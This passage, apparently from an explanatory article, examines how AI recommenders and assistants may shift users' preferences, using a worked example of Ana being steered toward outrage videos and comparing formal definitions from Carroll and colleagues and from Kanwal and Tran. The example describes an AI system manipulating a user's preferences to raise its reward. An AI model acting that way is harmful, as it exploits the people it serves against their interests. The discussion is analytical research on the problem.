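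Extending the example to three weeks changes the real-time result, because drama now totals 13 and outrage videos total 16, despite her initial dislike of them. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a broad class of cases with one irreversible change. If the period is long enough, real-time reward favours influencing the person whenever her average score after the change would be higher than it could be without it.

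Looking only one step ahead would favour documentaries here, but it isn't safe in general. A recommender that maximises the next click may choose clickbait, which one that planned further ahead would avoid because users eventually lose trust.

Following initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent harm either. If the developer fits Ana's preference model after she is hooked, the model will favour keeping her hooked. Refitting it regularly may not help, since she will keep choosing outrage videos. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preference would push him into that life and keep him there.

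Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of their eight definitions either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They acknowledge that ParetoUD is often too cautious. If the event listings were not available to Ana's assistant, the assistant would have to do nothing under this rule.

### Can reflection settle the matter?

Kanwal and Tran object to ParetoUD mainly because of this caution. They argue that influence is normal and unavoidable, and that schools, therapists and public health campaigns deliberately try to change what people want. They would have a system improve people's well-being, within limits on how it may change them, rather than avoid influence.

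One limit, inner coherence, restricts how far the system may set a person's immediate wants against her goals, identity and values. Another, reflective endorsement, restricts how much she may regret what happened when she looks back. In their notation, D_refl measures that regret from the viewpoint of her final preferences θ_T, and the system may act only if:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ stands for everything that happened along the way, and ε_refl is the amount of regret the designer will tolerate.

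As written, this condition has the same weakness as final reward. Once Ana is hooked on outrage videos, she looks back on the two weeks with approval, so the system meets the condition. The other limits would have to stop it, and those depend on how much conflict and influence the designer will allow. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, and it is more useful for identifying the judgements a designer has to make than for making them.

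Asking Ana beforehand whether she wants to become an outrage fan would give her earlier self a say in the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their framework to include such preferences about being influenced. But following these preferences would also block some good changes. People who have never enjoyed classical music may see no reason to acquire the taste, even if they would later be glad they had.

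### Why choices alone can't decide

Suppose Ana used to choose long replies but has chosen short ones in her last 20 comparisons. Each of these explanations would produce the same record.

| Why she now chooses short replies | What the model should do | What could reveal the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She has decided that long replies waste her time | Follow the change | Her reasons, and whether the change lasts |
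| She was tired | Give the new choices little weight | Repeating the questions when she is rested |
| She now reads replies on her phone | Follow the change only on her phone | A record of the device |
| The assistant has been showing her poor long replies | Show good ones before deciding | Offering replies that the assistant hasn't selected |

Keswani and colleagues had several sessions of choices from each participant and still couldn't tell why individuals had changed. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. That would help, but what people say may not match how they choose. In their study, the importance participants said they gave to patient features sometimes differed from the importance inferred from their choices.

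Knowing the cause of a change doesn't always settle whether it is legitimate. Suppose the assistant argues that short replies would save Ana an hour a week, and she thinks it over and agrees. Her preference has then changed through both her own reflection and the assistant's influence. Whether the developer should accept the change depends on facts that her choices don't reveal, such as whether the argument was honest, whether the assistant left out good reasons for long replies, and whether its maker benefits from shorter ones.

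If the videos in the outrage example were violin lessons, which Ana hates in the first week and loves from the second, many people would now want her later preferences to count, even though the mathematics and her choices would be the same. Carroll and colleagues use this kind of retelling to argue that the formal structure may not determine which influence is acceptable. More data about Ana wouldn't remove the problem, because their definitions conflict even when the system has complete knowledge of her preferences and how they would change.
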